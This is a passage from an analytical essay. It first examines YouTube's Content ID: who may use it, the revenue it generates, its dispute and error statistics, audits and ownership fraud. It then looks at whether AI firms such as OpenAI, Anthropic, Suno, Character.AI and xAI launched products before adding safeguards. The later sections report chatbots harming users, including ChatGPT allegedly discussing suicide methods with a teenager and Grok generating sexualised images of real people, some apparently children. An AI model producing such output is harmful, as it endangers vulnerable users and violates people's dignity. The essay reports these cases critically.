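In 2025, 7,626 organisations had direct access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, according to Arnórsson and colleagues. More than two million channels had access to the Copyright Match Tool in 2022. That tool can help small creators find copies of their videos, but it doesn't let them collect the advertising revenue from those copies.

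YouTube says it limits access to Content ID because a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In the first half of 2022, its reviewers judged that more than 5% of the videos people tried to remove through the public form were targets of abusive requests. For the restricted removal tools, the figure was 0.3% or lower. The comparison supports some screening, but it doesn't show how many more organisations YouTube could safely admit to Content ID. YouTube chooses who can use its restricted tools partly by their record of valid requests, so one would expect a lower rate of abuse.

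Because access is restricted, small copyright owners have to give an intermediary part of their revenue, search for copies themselves or let the copying continue. Some may reasonably decide that their songs would earn too little to justify the trouble.

### How a compliance cost became a business

Google had spent at least $100 million on Content ID by 2018. The system had paid copyright owners about $2 billion by 2016 and more than $7.5 billion by December 2021. The total had reached $12 billion by the end of 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

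The payments gave copyright owners a reason to leave infringing videos up. A label that removes a fan's video protects its rights but earns nothing from the people who wanted to watch. If it claims the video instead, it receives advertising revenue without having to find the fan or negotiate a licence, and YouTube keeps the video and its viewers. In 2024 owners chose to monetise more than 90% of claims. The money usually goes to the claimant instead of the uploader, even when the song is a small part of the video.

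The $12 billion went to copyright owners and does not include YouTube's share of the advertising revenue. Even a small share would have been enough for YouTube to recover its investment. If it had kept only 10% of the advertising revenue from claimed videos, a $12 billion payout to owners would imply about $1.3 billion for YouTube, well above the $100 million it invested. This comparison leaves out spending after 2018 and the cost of storing and streaming the videos.

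A safeguard that earns money can also strengthen the incentive to delay it. In the earlier example, a company that delayed and won had to pay 100 to add its safeguard. If the safeguard also brought the winner 200 in revenue, the value of delaying would rise from 280 to 360, while the value of complying early would rise from 80 to 100. Delaying gains more because the company that delays is more likely to win.

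Content ID could not have earned much for YouTube in 2005, when the site had little advertising and few agreements with copyright owners. It became valuable once YouTube had an audience to sell to advertisers and could share the proceeds with copyright owners. This gave YouTube a commercial reason to keep improving the safeguard after it had secured its position. Many AI safeguards, such as filters that stop chatbots from helping people make weapons, have no similar source of income.

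### Audible Magic sells matching to other platforms

A smaller platform can license fingerprinting from Audible Magic, founded in 1999, instead of building its own version of Content ID. In 2007, Myspace began testing the company's video-blocking technology. The video site Vimeo and the game-streaming service Twitch adopted it in 2014, and Twitch used it to mute copyrighted music in recorded broadcasts.

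Like Content ID, Audible Magic's technology can do more than find a match. One of its patents describes applying different copyright owners' rules and resolving their conflicting claims. The main difference is that Audible Magic sells its service to many platforms, while Content ID works only on YouTube. Google has considered offering rights management to other hosting services. King and Harrison (2015), in *Syndication including melody recognition and opt out*, patented a system for doing this that let owners and services choose whom they worked with, but a patent doesn't show that Google ever offered such a service.

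Licensing a copyright filter can cost far less than building one. Viacom's estimate of what Audible Magic would have cost YouTube is a tiny fraction of what Google later spent on Content ID. This partly answers EFF's argument that compulsory filters would entrench YouTube because no competitor could afford an equivalent. A competitor can license the matching technology, but it would still have to handle disputes, and it would need advertisers and agreements with copyright owners before its filter could earn money as YouTube's does.

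## How accurate and fair is automatic copyright enforcement?

Content ID is good at recognising recordings but much less reliable at identifying who owns the music, and it cannot determine whether a use is lawful. Uploaders dispute very few of its claims and win about two-thirds of the disputes. These figures don't show how many claims are wrong, because many people who receive a mistaken claim have good reasons not to dispute it.

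YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

### Why 0.35% is not the error rate

The 0.35% figure excludes wrong claims that uploaders accepted. How much this matters depends on how often uploaders dispute wrong claims and win. The table shows what 8.7 million overturned claims would imply at several hypothetical rates, assuming for simplicity that all of those claims were wrong.

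| Share of wrong claims that uploaders overturn | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 50% | 17 million | 0.7% |
| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1% | 870 million | 35% |

YouTube's dispute figures are compatible with every row.

Some of the overturned claims were probably correct. YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant doesn't respond, and a record label may not bother to defend a valid claim on a video that earns a few cents. A failed dispute is equally weak evidence that the claim was right, because the claimant decides whether to reject the dispute.

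According to YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and 94% of those uploaders did not appeal. Yet 54% of all appeals succeeded, a figure that includes appeals from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage. If everyone who gave up had appealed and won at the same rate, they would have overturned another 717,000 claims, raising the total overturned by a quarter. They would probably have won less often, since people with strong cases are more likely to persist. In 2025 the success rate on appeal was 75%.

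Courts correct almost none of these mistakes. Of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, only 10,698 reached the stage where the claimant had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those, or about 100 at most, led to a lawsuit.

### Does a low dispute rate show that the claims are right?

YouTube describes disputes as rare and its process as "real recourse" for uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material. It also says that uploaders most often contest claims made through the most widely available tools. In the second half of 2023, they contested over 7% of removals requested through the public form, but only 0.42% of Content ID claims. YouTube says the companies that use Content ID make fewer bad claims because it vets them.

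Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the first of these reports, which covered the first half of 2021. Uploaders had overturned about 2.2 million claims in that period, which the copyright researcher Paul Keller took as proof of excessive blocking. The title of Keller (2021), *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, includes the phrase "Overblocking is real". EFF welcomed the figures but accused YouTube of "spin" in how it interpreted the low dispute rate.

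Copyright owners leave most claimed videos online and take the advertising revenue, so "overblocking" is not quite the right word. Many uploaders earn nothing from advertising and lose no money from such a claim, which helps explain why so few object.

Uploaders may contest copyright enforcement more often when they have more to lose. In 2023, they contested 1.8% of the removals made with the Copyright Match Tool and 1.5% of those made with another restricted tool, about four times the rate for Content ID claims, even though contesting a removal is riskier than disputing a claim. The vetting and the videos differed, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that the low rate for Content ID reflects low stakes as well as accurate claims.

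### Why do uploaders stay silent?

An EFF white paper, based partly on interviews with three video creators, found that they worried about triggering the system and often edited their videos to avoid a match, even when they thought their use was legal. A critic who shortens a film clip for this reason generates no claim or dispute, so YouTube's figures can't measure this loss.

Creators also face uncertainty. Platforms often give them little explanation when acting against them, so they trade theories about what triggers a claim. Some complain publicly instead of relying on the formal process, a practice that *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* examines. Public complaints probably work best for people who already have a large audience.

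Even creators with large audiences receive copyright claims. Universal Music made a series of them against Rick Beato, a music commentator with more than five million subscribers, even though his videos probably send listeners to Universal's catalogue. *Rick Beato and the Miracle of YouTube* suggests two explanations. Universal may have wanted the revenue, or a contractor may have filed the claims automatically without anyone senior at the label knowing, in which case Beato would have been disputing claims that nobody at Universal had decided to make.

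### What happened when researchers uploaded test videos?

Researchers can measure errors more directly by uploading videos whose copyright status they already know. *Out of Tune* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert), an early version of the study by Arnórsson and colleagues, did this with several thousand private videos and recorded how Content ID responded. By August 2025, when Bechtold presented the work at a conference, the researchers had uploaded more than 10,000. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet published detailed notes on the talk as *IPSC* (Tushnet, 2025).

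One part of the audit used recordings of classical works. The works were clearly out of copyright, and the makers of the recordings had released them under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. Content ID still flagged 45% of the recordings. The researchers mainly blamed "copyright trolls", companies that collect money by claiming works they have no right to.

The 45% is a false positive rate for one difficult kind of lawful video, not the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong. If free recordings of old classical music are a tiny part of uploads, these errors would make up a small share of the 2.5 billion claims. But they are a serious problem for music teachers and amateur orchestras, who upload this kind of music.

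Ulrich Kaiser, a German professor of music theory, reported the same problem in 2018. He had uploaded recordings old enough to be out of copyright in Germany and received claims on music by Schubert, Wagner and others, including a recording of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony.

The audit also tested 4,000 protected music tracks from Spotify, which varied in popularity and came from both large and small labels. Content ID claimed 54.6% of them. According to Tushnet, the claim rate was 37.5% higher for major labels than for smaller ones, and four claimants made over half of the claims.

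Content ID failed to claim almost half of the protected tracks. The fingerprinting itself may have failed less often, because the software can only recognise music that someone has supplied. Bechtold said the technology works well, and Bechtold and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

Tushnet herself questioned whether all the unclaimed tracks belonged to real small labels. Spotify fills some playlists with music it owns and might not care whether anyone copies that music to YouTube. If the sample contained many such tracks, the 45.4% figure overstates what small labels are losing. The overall gap between large and small labels could also be smaller than it looks.

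### Did the software mishear, or did someone lie?

It is hard to say what went wrong with the classical recordings. Content ID may have wrongly matched one pianist's performance of Bach to another's, or it may have correctly recognised the piece but relied on a company's false claim to own it. Bechtold told the conference that Content ID can't distinguish different performances of Bach. When an audience member pointed out that the system always works from a recording, he agreed and questioned whether a fingerprint could capture the underlying composition.

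The pattern of claims suggests that bad ownership data was a large part of the problem. LatinAutorPerf, which licenses music for Latin American songwriters' societies, made the most claims, three times as many as Universal, which came second. If the software were only confusing one performance with another, we would expect the companies with the largest libraries of classical recordings to make the most claims. We can't infer anyone's intentions from this pattern, since careless record-keeping could also produce it.

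Another member of the audience objected to the word "troll". A troll enforces a real right too aggressively, whereas someone who claims a right that doesn't exist is committing fraud. The distinction matters because checking who owns a work would stop the fraud but not the aggressive enforcement.

The audit also found that Content ID often applies claims in countries where the work is no longer protected. Copyright in an older composition generally lasts for 95 years from publication in the United States, but for 70 years after the composer's death in the European Union. Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, from 1913, is therefore free to use in the United States but protected in the EU until the end of 2041. Because of how claimants had filled in a database, Content ID applied claims on such compositions worldwide in 60% of cases, which in effect subjected American users to European copyright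 terms.

### Claiming other people's music

False ownership claims can be profitable. Jose Teran and Webster Batista, who ran the company MediaMuv, claimed the rights to more than 50,000 songs and collected about $23 million in royalties over roughly four years. They gained access to Content ID through a rights-management firm, AdRev, and looked for music that nobody was collecting money for. Both men pleaded guilty to US federal charges, and in 2023 a judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison.

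The fraud averaged around $460 a song, which many owners might never have missed. It also depended on the gap the audit measured among smaller labels. When a musician has no practical way to register a song, a false claim to it won't conflict with anyone else's. Restricting access to Content ID keeps out some dishonest claimants, but it also leaves more unregistered music for any who get in to claim.

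Newer businesses can make false claims too. In October 2026, YouTube removed a video of the writer and musician Samantha Shokin performing a 50-second version of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, after a complaint from a company called Media Nov Records. The video had gained 125,000 views in four years. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, links the company to about 500 YouTube channels full of AI-generated material.

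YouTube rejected both of Shokin's counter-notices, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and advised her to contact the company. The company didn't answer her emails, and she couldn't find a working phone number for it. The day after Gault's article appeared, IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that Media Nov had withdrawn the claim.

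Shokin's case appears to have involved a removal request rather than an automatic claim, but it exposes a weakness in how YouTube handles ownership. YouTube says it can't decide who owns a work, yet it does decide whether an uploader's explanation is good enough to pass on. In the second half of 2023, it passed on only 21% of counter-notices. Many of the rest were surely hopeless, such as those from people who thought that crediting the owner gave them permission. But Shokin had to convince YouTube that she had a right to her own recording, while Media Nov's claim had been enough to take it down.

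Honest claimants can also make invalid claims. Dozens of dance tracks had used Shokin's voice, which their producers had bought in a sample pack. If a producer registers such a track, the reference file contains her voice, and Content ID could match it to her original. YouTube lists songs built on a licensed beat among the common causes of invalid claims.

### Mistakes about the law

Some unjustified claims target copying that the law allows. For example, a New York University panel on how courts compare songs had to play the songs to explain the legal test. A music company with rights to one of the songs still blocked the video, according to the law school's Engelberg Center (2020).

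It is also hard to tell whether a parody was rightly taken down. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) followed 1,839 music video parodies on YouTube from January 2012 to December 2016, and about a third had been taken down by the end. Some of those takedowns may have been justified, since a parody can copy more than the law allows. To find out which, someone would have had to watch the videos and apply a particular country's law.

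Gray and Suzor (2020) collected data on 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained a language model to sort them into categories that had caused copyright disputes. They could then compare how often Content ID and formal takedown notices removed each kind of video. This gave much more detail than YouTube's own statistics, which combine all the categories. But even with a sample this large, removal rates don't show how many of the removals were mistaken.

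Their method also can't detect claims that leave a video online and redirect its revenue, as most claims do. The audit could detect them because the researchers owned the test accounts, but it covered a much smaller and less typical set of videos. Gray and Suzor's *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube* argues that understanding automated systems requires new research infrastructure that can follow them over time and across platforms. YouTube could make this research much easier by letting researchers examine a random sample of claims.

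### What Content ID misses

Large copyright owners also suffer when automatic enforcement misses pirated copies. In 2025 researcher Krzysztof Franaszek found many pirated films and television programmes on YouTube, including a Disney film that over 200,000 people had watched there. According to TechSpot, a YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the previous year. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a system can flag billions of videos and still miss many others.

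The spokesman's better point was that owners leave about 90% of flagged videos online. A viewer who finds a pirated film usually can't tell whether Content ID missed it or the studio has left it up to collect the advertising revenue. Counting pirated films on the site will therefore overstate how many Content ID failed to recognise.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

| Mistake | Example | Who usually bears the cost | What YouTube has tried |
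|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Confusing two performances of Bach | The uploader | Removing reference files that contain indistinct sounds |
| Ownership data | A false claim to a folk song | The uploader, and the true owner if someone else collects the royalties | Restricting access and reviewing reference files |
| Legal judgement | Blocking a lecture that plays a song | The uploader and the audience | Faster appeals and limits on some manual claims |
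| Missing reference file | An unregistered song from a small label | The copyright owner | Simpler tools and access through intermediaries |

Wrong claims hurt uploaders most, and uploaders can lose money even when a claim is right. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that the debate has focused on blocked videos and neglected what users lose when someone else takes the revenue. A court that found infringement would have to consider how much of a video's value came from the music, whereas Content ID can give the claimant all of the video's advertising income.

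YouTube loses much less, because when a false claimant takes the revenue, the video stays online and YouTube can keep its share of the advertising. Most individual mistakes therefore cost it almost nothing, but it still has reasons to care, because unfair claims drive creators away and dishonest ones anger copyright owners.

Small copyright owners are harmed when enforcement misses infringing copies. In 2025 the 4,454 active users of Content ID made 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, an average of about 560,000 claims each. Another 295,531 owners used the public form. A small label can reach Content ID through an intermediary, but the usual fee is 20–30% of the revenue, according to Tushnet's notes. A major label with direct access would not pay this fee.

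YouTube's argument that open tools attract more abuse, which it uses to justify restricting access, still has some merit. In 2025 its reviewers judged that more than 6% of removal requests made through the public form were probably false ownership claims. But the MediaMuv fraud shows that intermediaries don't always keep dishonest claimants out.

### Have the fixes worked?

YouTube's monitoring of reference files may be the most useful fix, because correcting one file can help thousands of uploaders who would never have filed a dispute. YouTube uses software and staff to look for files that contain public domain footage, nature sounds or material the claimant has only licensed. The claimant can remove the suspicious part, withdraw the file or ask for another review. If the claimant doesn't respond, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim based on it.

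YouTube has also reviewed who can use Content ID. The number of organisations with access fell slightly in 2025, and YouTube said in its transparency report, covered by TorrentFreak, that it may move claimants who no longer need Content ID to a less powerful tool. This addresses whether claimants need the system more directly than whether their claims are accurate. YouTube doesn't publish an error rate for each claimant, which would let outsiders see whether a few companies make most of the mistaken claims.

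YouTube made appeals faster in September 2022. It cut the time a claimant has to answer an appeal from 30 days to 7, and let some uploaders with blocked videos skip the first dispute. For uploaders who skip it, the longest possible wait for the claimant's decisions fell from 60 days to 7. This matters a great deal for news videos, which may lose most of their audience within two months. Uploaders used this option 94,343 times in the second half of 2023. The claimant still decides the appeal, though, so the process is no more independent than before.

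YouTube has also tried to limit trivial claims. In 2019 it stopped copyright owners from taking a video's revenue when they manually claimed a very short clip, or music that happened to be playing in the background. The rule didn't apply to automatic claims, which make up the great majority of claims.

Asked at the conference whether YouTube could do more, Bechtold answered that the large companies might have settled into an equilibrium over two decades, and that further improvements might cost too much. Cost may explain why YouTube doesn't have lawyers assess every dispute, but it is a weaker excuse for the false claims on Beethoven and Bach, since a list of composers who died centuries ago would be cheap to compile. The list would not settle every case, because a modern recording or arrangement of Bach can have its own copyright, but YouTube could use it to send claims on the original compositions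 to a person for review.

YouTube's latest fix lets uploaders clear a copyright claim without disputing it. In November 2026 it began offering creators outside the European Economic Area four AI-generated instrumentals, each three minutes long, to replace a claimed song (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*). This is convenient for someone who used a song without permission and doesn't mind losing it. An uploader with a valid licence can also clear a mistaken claim this way, but the video loses its music and the mistake isn't counted in the dispute figures.

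## Have AI companies launched first and added safeguards later?

AI companies have often launched consumer products without a safeguard they knew about, then added it after a lawsuit or a public outcry. But none of the six cases below clearly meets all three conditions for growing first and complying later, mostly because the companies gave in to pressure before they had market power. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before it had parental controls, but there is little public evidence that OpenAI delayed the controls in order to grow.

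### Sora 2 changed its copyright policy in three days

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. Anyone with an invitation could type a request and get a ten-second clip with sound. Users soon made clips of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and Pikachu on a barbecue.

Sora would use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. Owners couldn't opt out once for everything, but had to ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag particular videos, as *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains. This left copyright owners to police infringement, much as notice and takedown does. But Congress wrote the safe harbour for material that users store on a site, and it probably doesn't cover a clip made by the company's own model. On launch day Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warned that OpenAI was opening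 itself up to lawsuits, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025).

OpenAI could have done more to protect cartoon characters from the start, because it already restricted the use of celebrities' faces. Renbarger, Dotan and Weber (2025) tried the app in its first week for *OpenAI's Sora 2 Heralds the AI Era for Social Media* and found that it would not depict celebrities who had not linked an account to their likeness. Recognising every cartoon character is harder, but OpenAI was already offering to block characters on request, so it could at least have blocked the best-known ones before launch.

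Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, was unusually direct about the company's motives. He told Renbarger and her co-authors that too many guardrails would have stifled users' creativity, that competitors allowed the same kinds of video, and that "we don't want it to be at a competitive disadvantage". In Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*, Bryn Mooser called this "a take you don't say out loud". Mooser's studio, Asteria, had helped develop a rival video tool.

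A few hours after Shetty's remarks appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that copyright owners would get controls closer to the opt-in system for faces. His post, which Cartoon Brew reprinted, presented the change as a result of learning from use. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before launch, but could "do more than just theorize" with a product out. He later told reporters that video had "felt more different to images than people expected" and that OpenAI had failed to slow the app's early growth (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*).

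OpenAI may well have underestimated the reaction, but it had been through similar disputes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) describes two. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson after she objected. In March 2025 its image generator produced a large number of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, although copyright doesn't protect a style. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted rights holders before and after Sora's release, and denied that the opt-out policy was a publicity stunt.

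Hollywood agents gave a harsher account. *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* quotes an agency executive who called OpenAI "purposely misleading" and said it had talked up an opt-in system before launch. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* adds that some agencies heard their clients would have to opt in, while others heard they would have to opt out. The agents were in a heated negotiation with OpenAI, so their accounts deserve some caution, though staff at several agencies made similar allegations.

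The new filter blocked too much. Eight days after the launch, Sora was rejecting all sorts of requests, even for characters in the public domain, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. OpenAI was slower to restrict videos of dead celebrities. It restricted those of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's presenter Mister Rogers only after families and an actors' union protested, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

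For a while, Sora seemed to be following YouTube's path from infringement to licensing. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal ended with it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that no money had changed hands. The app shut down on 26 April. In October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported an effort to bring the model back as a tool for film-makers.

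The copyright filter may not have caused Sora's failure. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Sora Is in Serious Trouble*, wrote in October 2025 that it had driven users away, but the app was still top of Apple's free chart several days after Altman's announcement. The steepest falls reported by Campaign Asia's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, billion-dollar Disney deal comes to an end* came later. US downloads fell by 32% in December and another 45% in January, to about 63% below November's level. The novelty may have worn off. Sora also used a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for other products.

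Sora meets the conditions on knowledge and motive but not the one on timing. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compared Sora to early YouTube, which it said was an "infringement engine" until a lawsuit forced the company to fingerprint uploads. But YouTube signed up for fingerprinting five months before Viacom sued. The article also overlooks how quickly OpenAI gave way, changing its policy while Sora was still invitation-only. YouTube introduced Content ID almost two years after its official launch.

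### Anthropic pirated books before it bought them

The Anthropic lawsuit produced the closest evidence in AI to YouTube's internal emails. Books are hidden inside a model's training data, so their authors couldn't see the copying as easily as Disney could see its characters on Sora, and the copying went on for years before anyone sued.

Anthropic's founders started the company in January 2021, and by the end of February one of them, Ben Mann, had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more from the pirate site LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another pirate library. Judge William Alsup described this history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), and wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to steal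 them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

The word "steal" is Alsup's, although the Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, presents it as close to what the company's leaders said. Alsup was also ruling before a trial, so he had to draw factual inferences in favour of the authors, who opposed the motion. Still, the dates and the quotation are strong evidence that Anthropic knew the books were pirated and took them because buying or licensing them would have taken more time and trouble. That is close to a growth motive, but saving money could also explain it.

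Anthropic changed how it acquired books before the authors sued in August 2024. Its staff had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed a few publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse and bought millions of printed books instead. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The Washington Post's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars.

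Anthropic wanted to keep its book-scanning project secret. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan* (Price, 2026) quotes a planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Although such secrecy usually looks bad, Alsup held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, and so was training on them. He ruled against Anthropic only over its library of pirated books, which it had kept even after deciding not to train on some of them.

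This partly supports the industry's argument that training on copyrighted work is legal. But it doesn't excuse the downloads, since a company can believe that training on a book is legal and still know it shouldn't pirate the book.

The threat of damages forced Anthropic to settle. After Alsup's ruling, the law professor Ed Lee warned of potentially "business-ending" liability, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 482,460 works in the final settlement would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 per work, and about $362 million at the $750 minimum. The two sides agreed on $1.5 billion in August 2025, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. Several people have appealed since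 the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The settlement covers only Anthropic's past use of the books as training material. Authors can still sue over what its models produce or over any future copying. The settlement cost less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company. In the worked example of when delay is profitable, the penalty was 40% of the value of winning. A developer looking back at these figures might conclude that piracy had been affordable, although a valuation isn't cash and nobody could have predicted this one in 2021.

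Anthropic doesn't clearly meet the condition on timing. When it began buying books, it could afford to comply because it had billions of dollars in backing from Amazon and Google. But it hadn't secured its market, since Claude had been public for only about a year and customers could easily have switched to ChatGPT.

Documents from a separate lawsuit show that Meta also took books from pirate libraries, and a 2024 internal email called digital book archives "essential" for competing with other AI companies, according to Harici. Meta had enormous market power in social media at the time but was trying to catch up in AI.

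### Suno and Udio signed licences after the record labels sued

Suno and Udio generate complete songs, with vocals, from a short written description. Suno released its app to the public in December 2023 and Udio in April 2024, both without licences from the major labels. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in June 2024.

Suno's founders must have known that people license music, but the company started without deals with the labels. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had had such deals at the start, because it needed to build the product without those constraints. His view doesn't establish why the founders made that choice, but investors rarely say this publicly about companies they have backed.

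In court, Suno admitted that it had trained on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality available on the open internet. It argued that this was fair use, because a model that learns from songs to make new ones is not copying them. No court had yet ruled on that argument for music. Alsup's later ruling on books gave it some support, but his reasoning about pirated copies counted against Suno, and the labels then accused the company of ripping songs from YouTube.

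Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, about 18 months after its launch. It immediately stopped users from downloading their songs, which infuriated many of them, and promised a licensed service for 2026. Warner made deals with both Udio and Suno in November. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to limit downloads. It had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, so it negotiated with far more money than it had at launch.

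Like Crunchyroll, Suno gathered an audience with unlicensed material and then offered copyright owners a share in it. But one licence did not end its legal troubles. Late in 2026, one judge in northern California had five music copyright cases against Suno, and courts in Massachusetts and Illinois had four more, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. Musicians including the Chicks had also joined a separate claim based on publicity and privacy rights.

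Among the copyright cases, Suno matches the pattern most closely because it was the best-known AI music service when it signed with Warner. It is less clear that Suno had market power, since listeners lose little by trying another music generator and Suno lacks the network effect that kept people on YouTube.

### Character.AI's limits on teenagers came after the first deaths

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends and romantic partners. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google and left after the company declined to release it. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies wouldn't launch anything fun because they saw too much risk to their brands. He also said that an AI doctor would take a long time to get right, but an AI friend could launch quickly because it was only entertainment.

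The service opened to the public in September 2022. In the United States it accepted users from the age of 13 and did not check the ages they gave. The Pew Research Center found in late 2025 that 9% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used it, which would be nearly two million people. The company said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users worldwide, but it relied mostly on the ages users gave. The true share was probably higher, although Pew's figure may include occasional users.

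In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of the characters, killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. The company announced new protections around the same time, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline. It added a separate model for teenagers that December and reports for parents in March 2025. More families sued. In November 2025, more than three years after launch and 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

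Character.AI argued in its defence that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, a question no court had settled. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

Some of the missing protections were simple. Many websites already showed helpline messages when users mentioned suicide, and Character.AI could have done the same from the start. Reliable age checks were harder and raised privacy concerns. Shazeer's remarks show that he valued speed, but they don't show that anyone at the company rejected a particular protection because it would drive users away. Internal messages might show whether anyone did, but the settlement made it less likely that they would become public at a trial.

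Character.AI never secured its position, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google had rehired both founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology. Much of that money went to investors. The worked example treats a company as a single decision-maker that gains by winning and loses by failing, but at Character.AI the people who had chosen to launch quickly were paid before the lawsuit and the bankruptcy.

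### ChatGPT had no parental controls for almost three years

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no way to check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13. The order made OpenAI aware of the problem, if it was not already, and the company took the service offline in Italy. It restored access in April 2023 after adding a screen that asked users to confirm their age.

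On 29 September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate which users were under 18 and giving them a more restricted version. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

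OpenAI gave two explanations. It said it had learned from experience that ChatGPT's safeguards, such as directing people to helplines, could become less reliable in long conversations. Altman wrote that protecting teenagers conflicted with adults' privacy and freedom, because a company can't separate the two groups without learning more about everyone. The first explanation may account for failures in particular conversations, but not for the lack of parental controls, which games consoles and streaming services had offered for years. The second is a better reason to hesitate over age checks than over an optional link between a parent's account and a child's.

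J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen saw the same pattern in Sora's launch and in later lawsuits against OpenAI, which involved four people who had died by suicide. He told Fortune (2025) that the company would "rather get a product out there" than test it properly first. But Branch had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI made its decisions.

The most relevant internal evidence dates from October 2025, when Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that its new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to the New York Times. OpenAI's managers therefore knew by then that some safety measures could reduce engagement. But no public evidence shows that they delayed parental controls or age checks for this reason in 2023 or 2024.

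The timing fits the pattern better here than in any other case. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users when the controls arrived and was by far the best-known chatbot. But the controls came within five weeks of a lawsuit over a child's death, and ChatGPT's lead did not prompt them. Instagram's delay with private accounts for teenagers was similar.

### Grok undressed real people on request

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

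xAI had plenty of warning. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge found that its video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Competitors also had working restrictions. Sora's much stricter rules on real people, whatever its failings on copyright, show that a developer could offer a popular image tool without allowing this.

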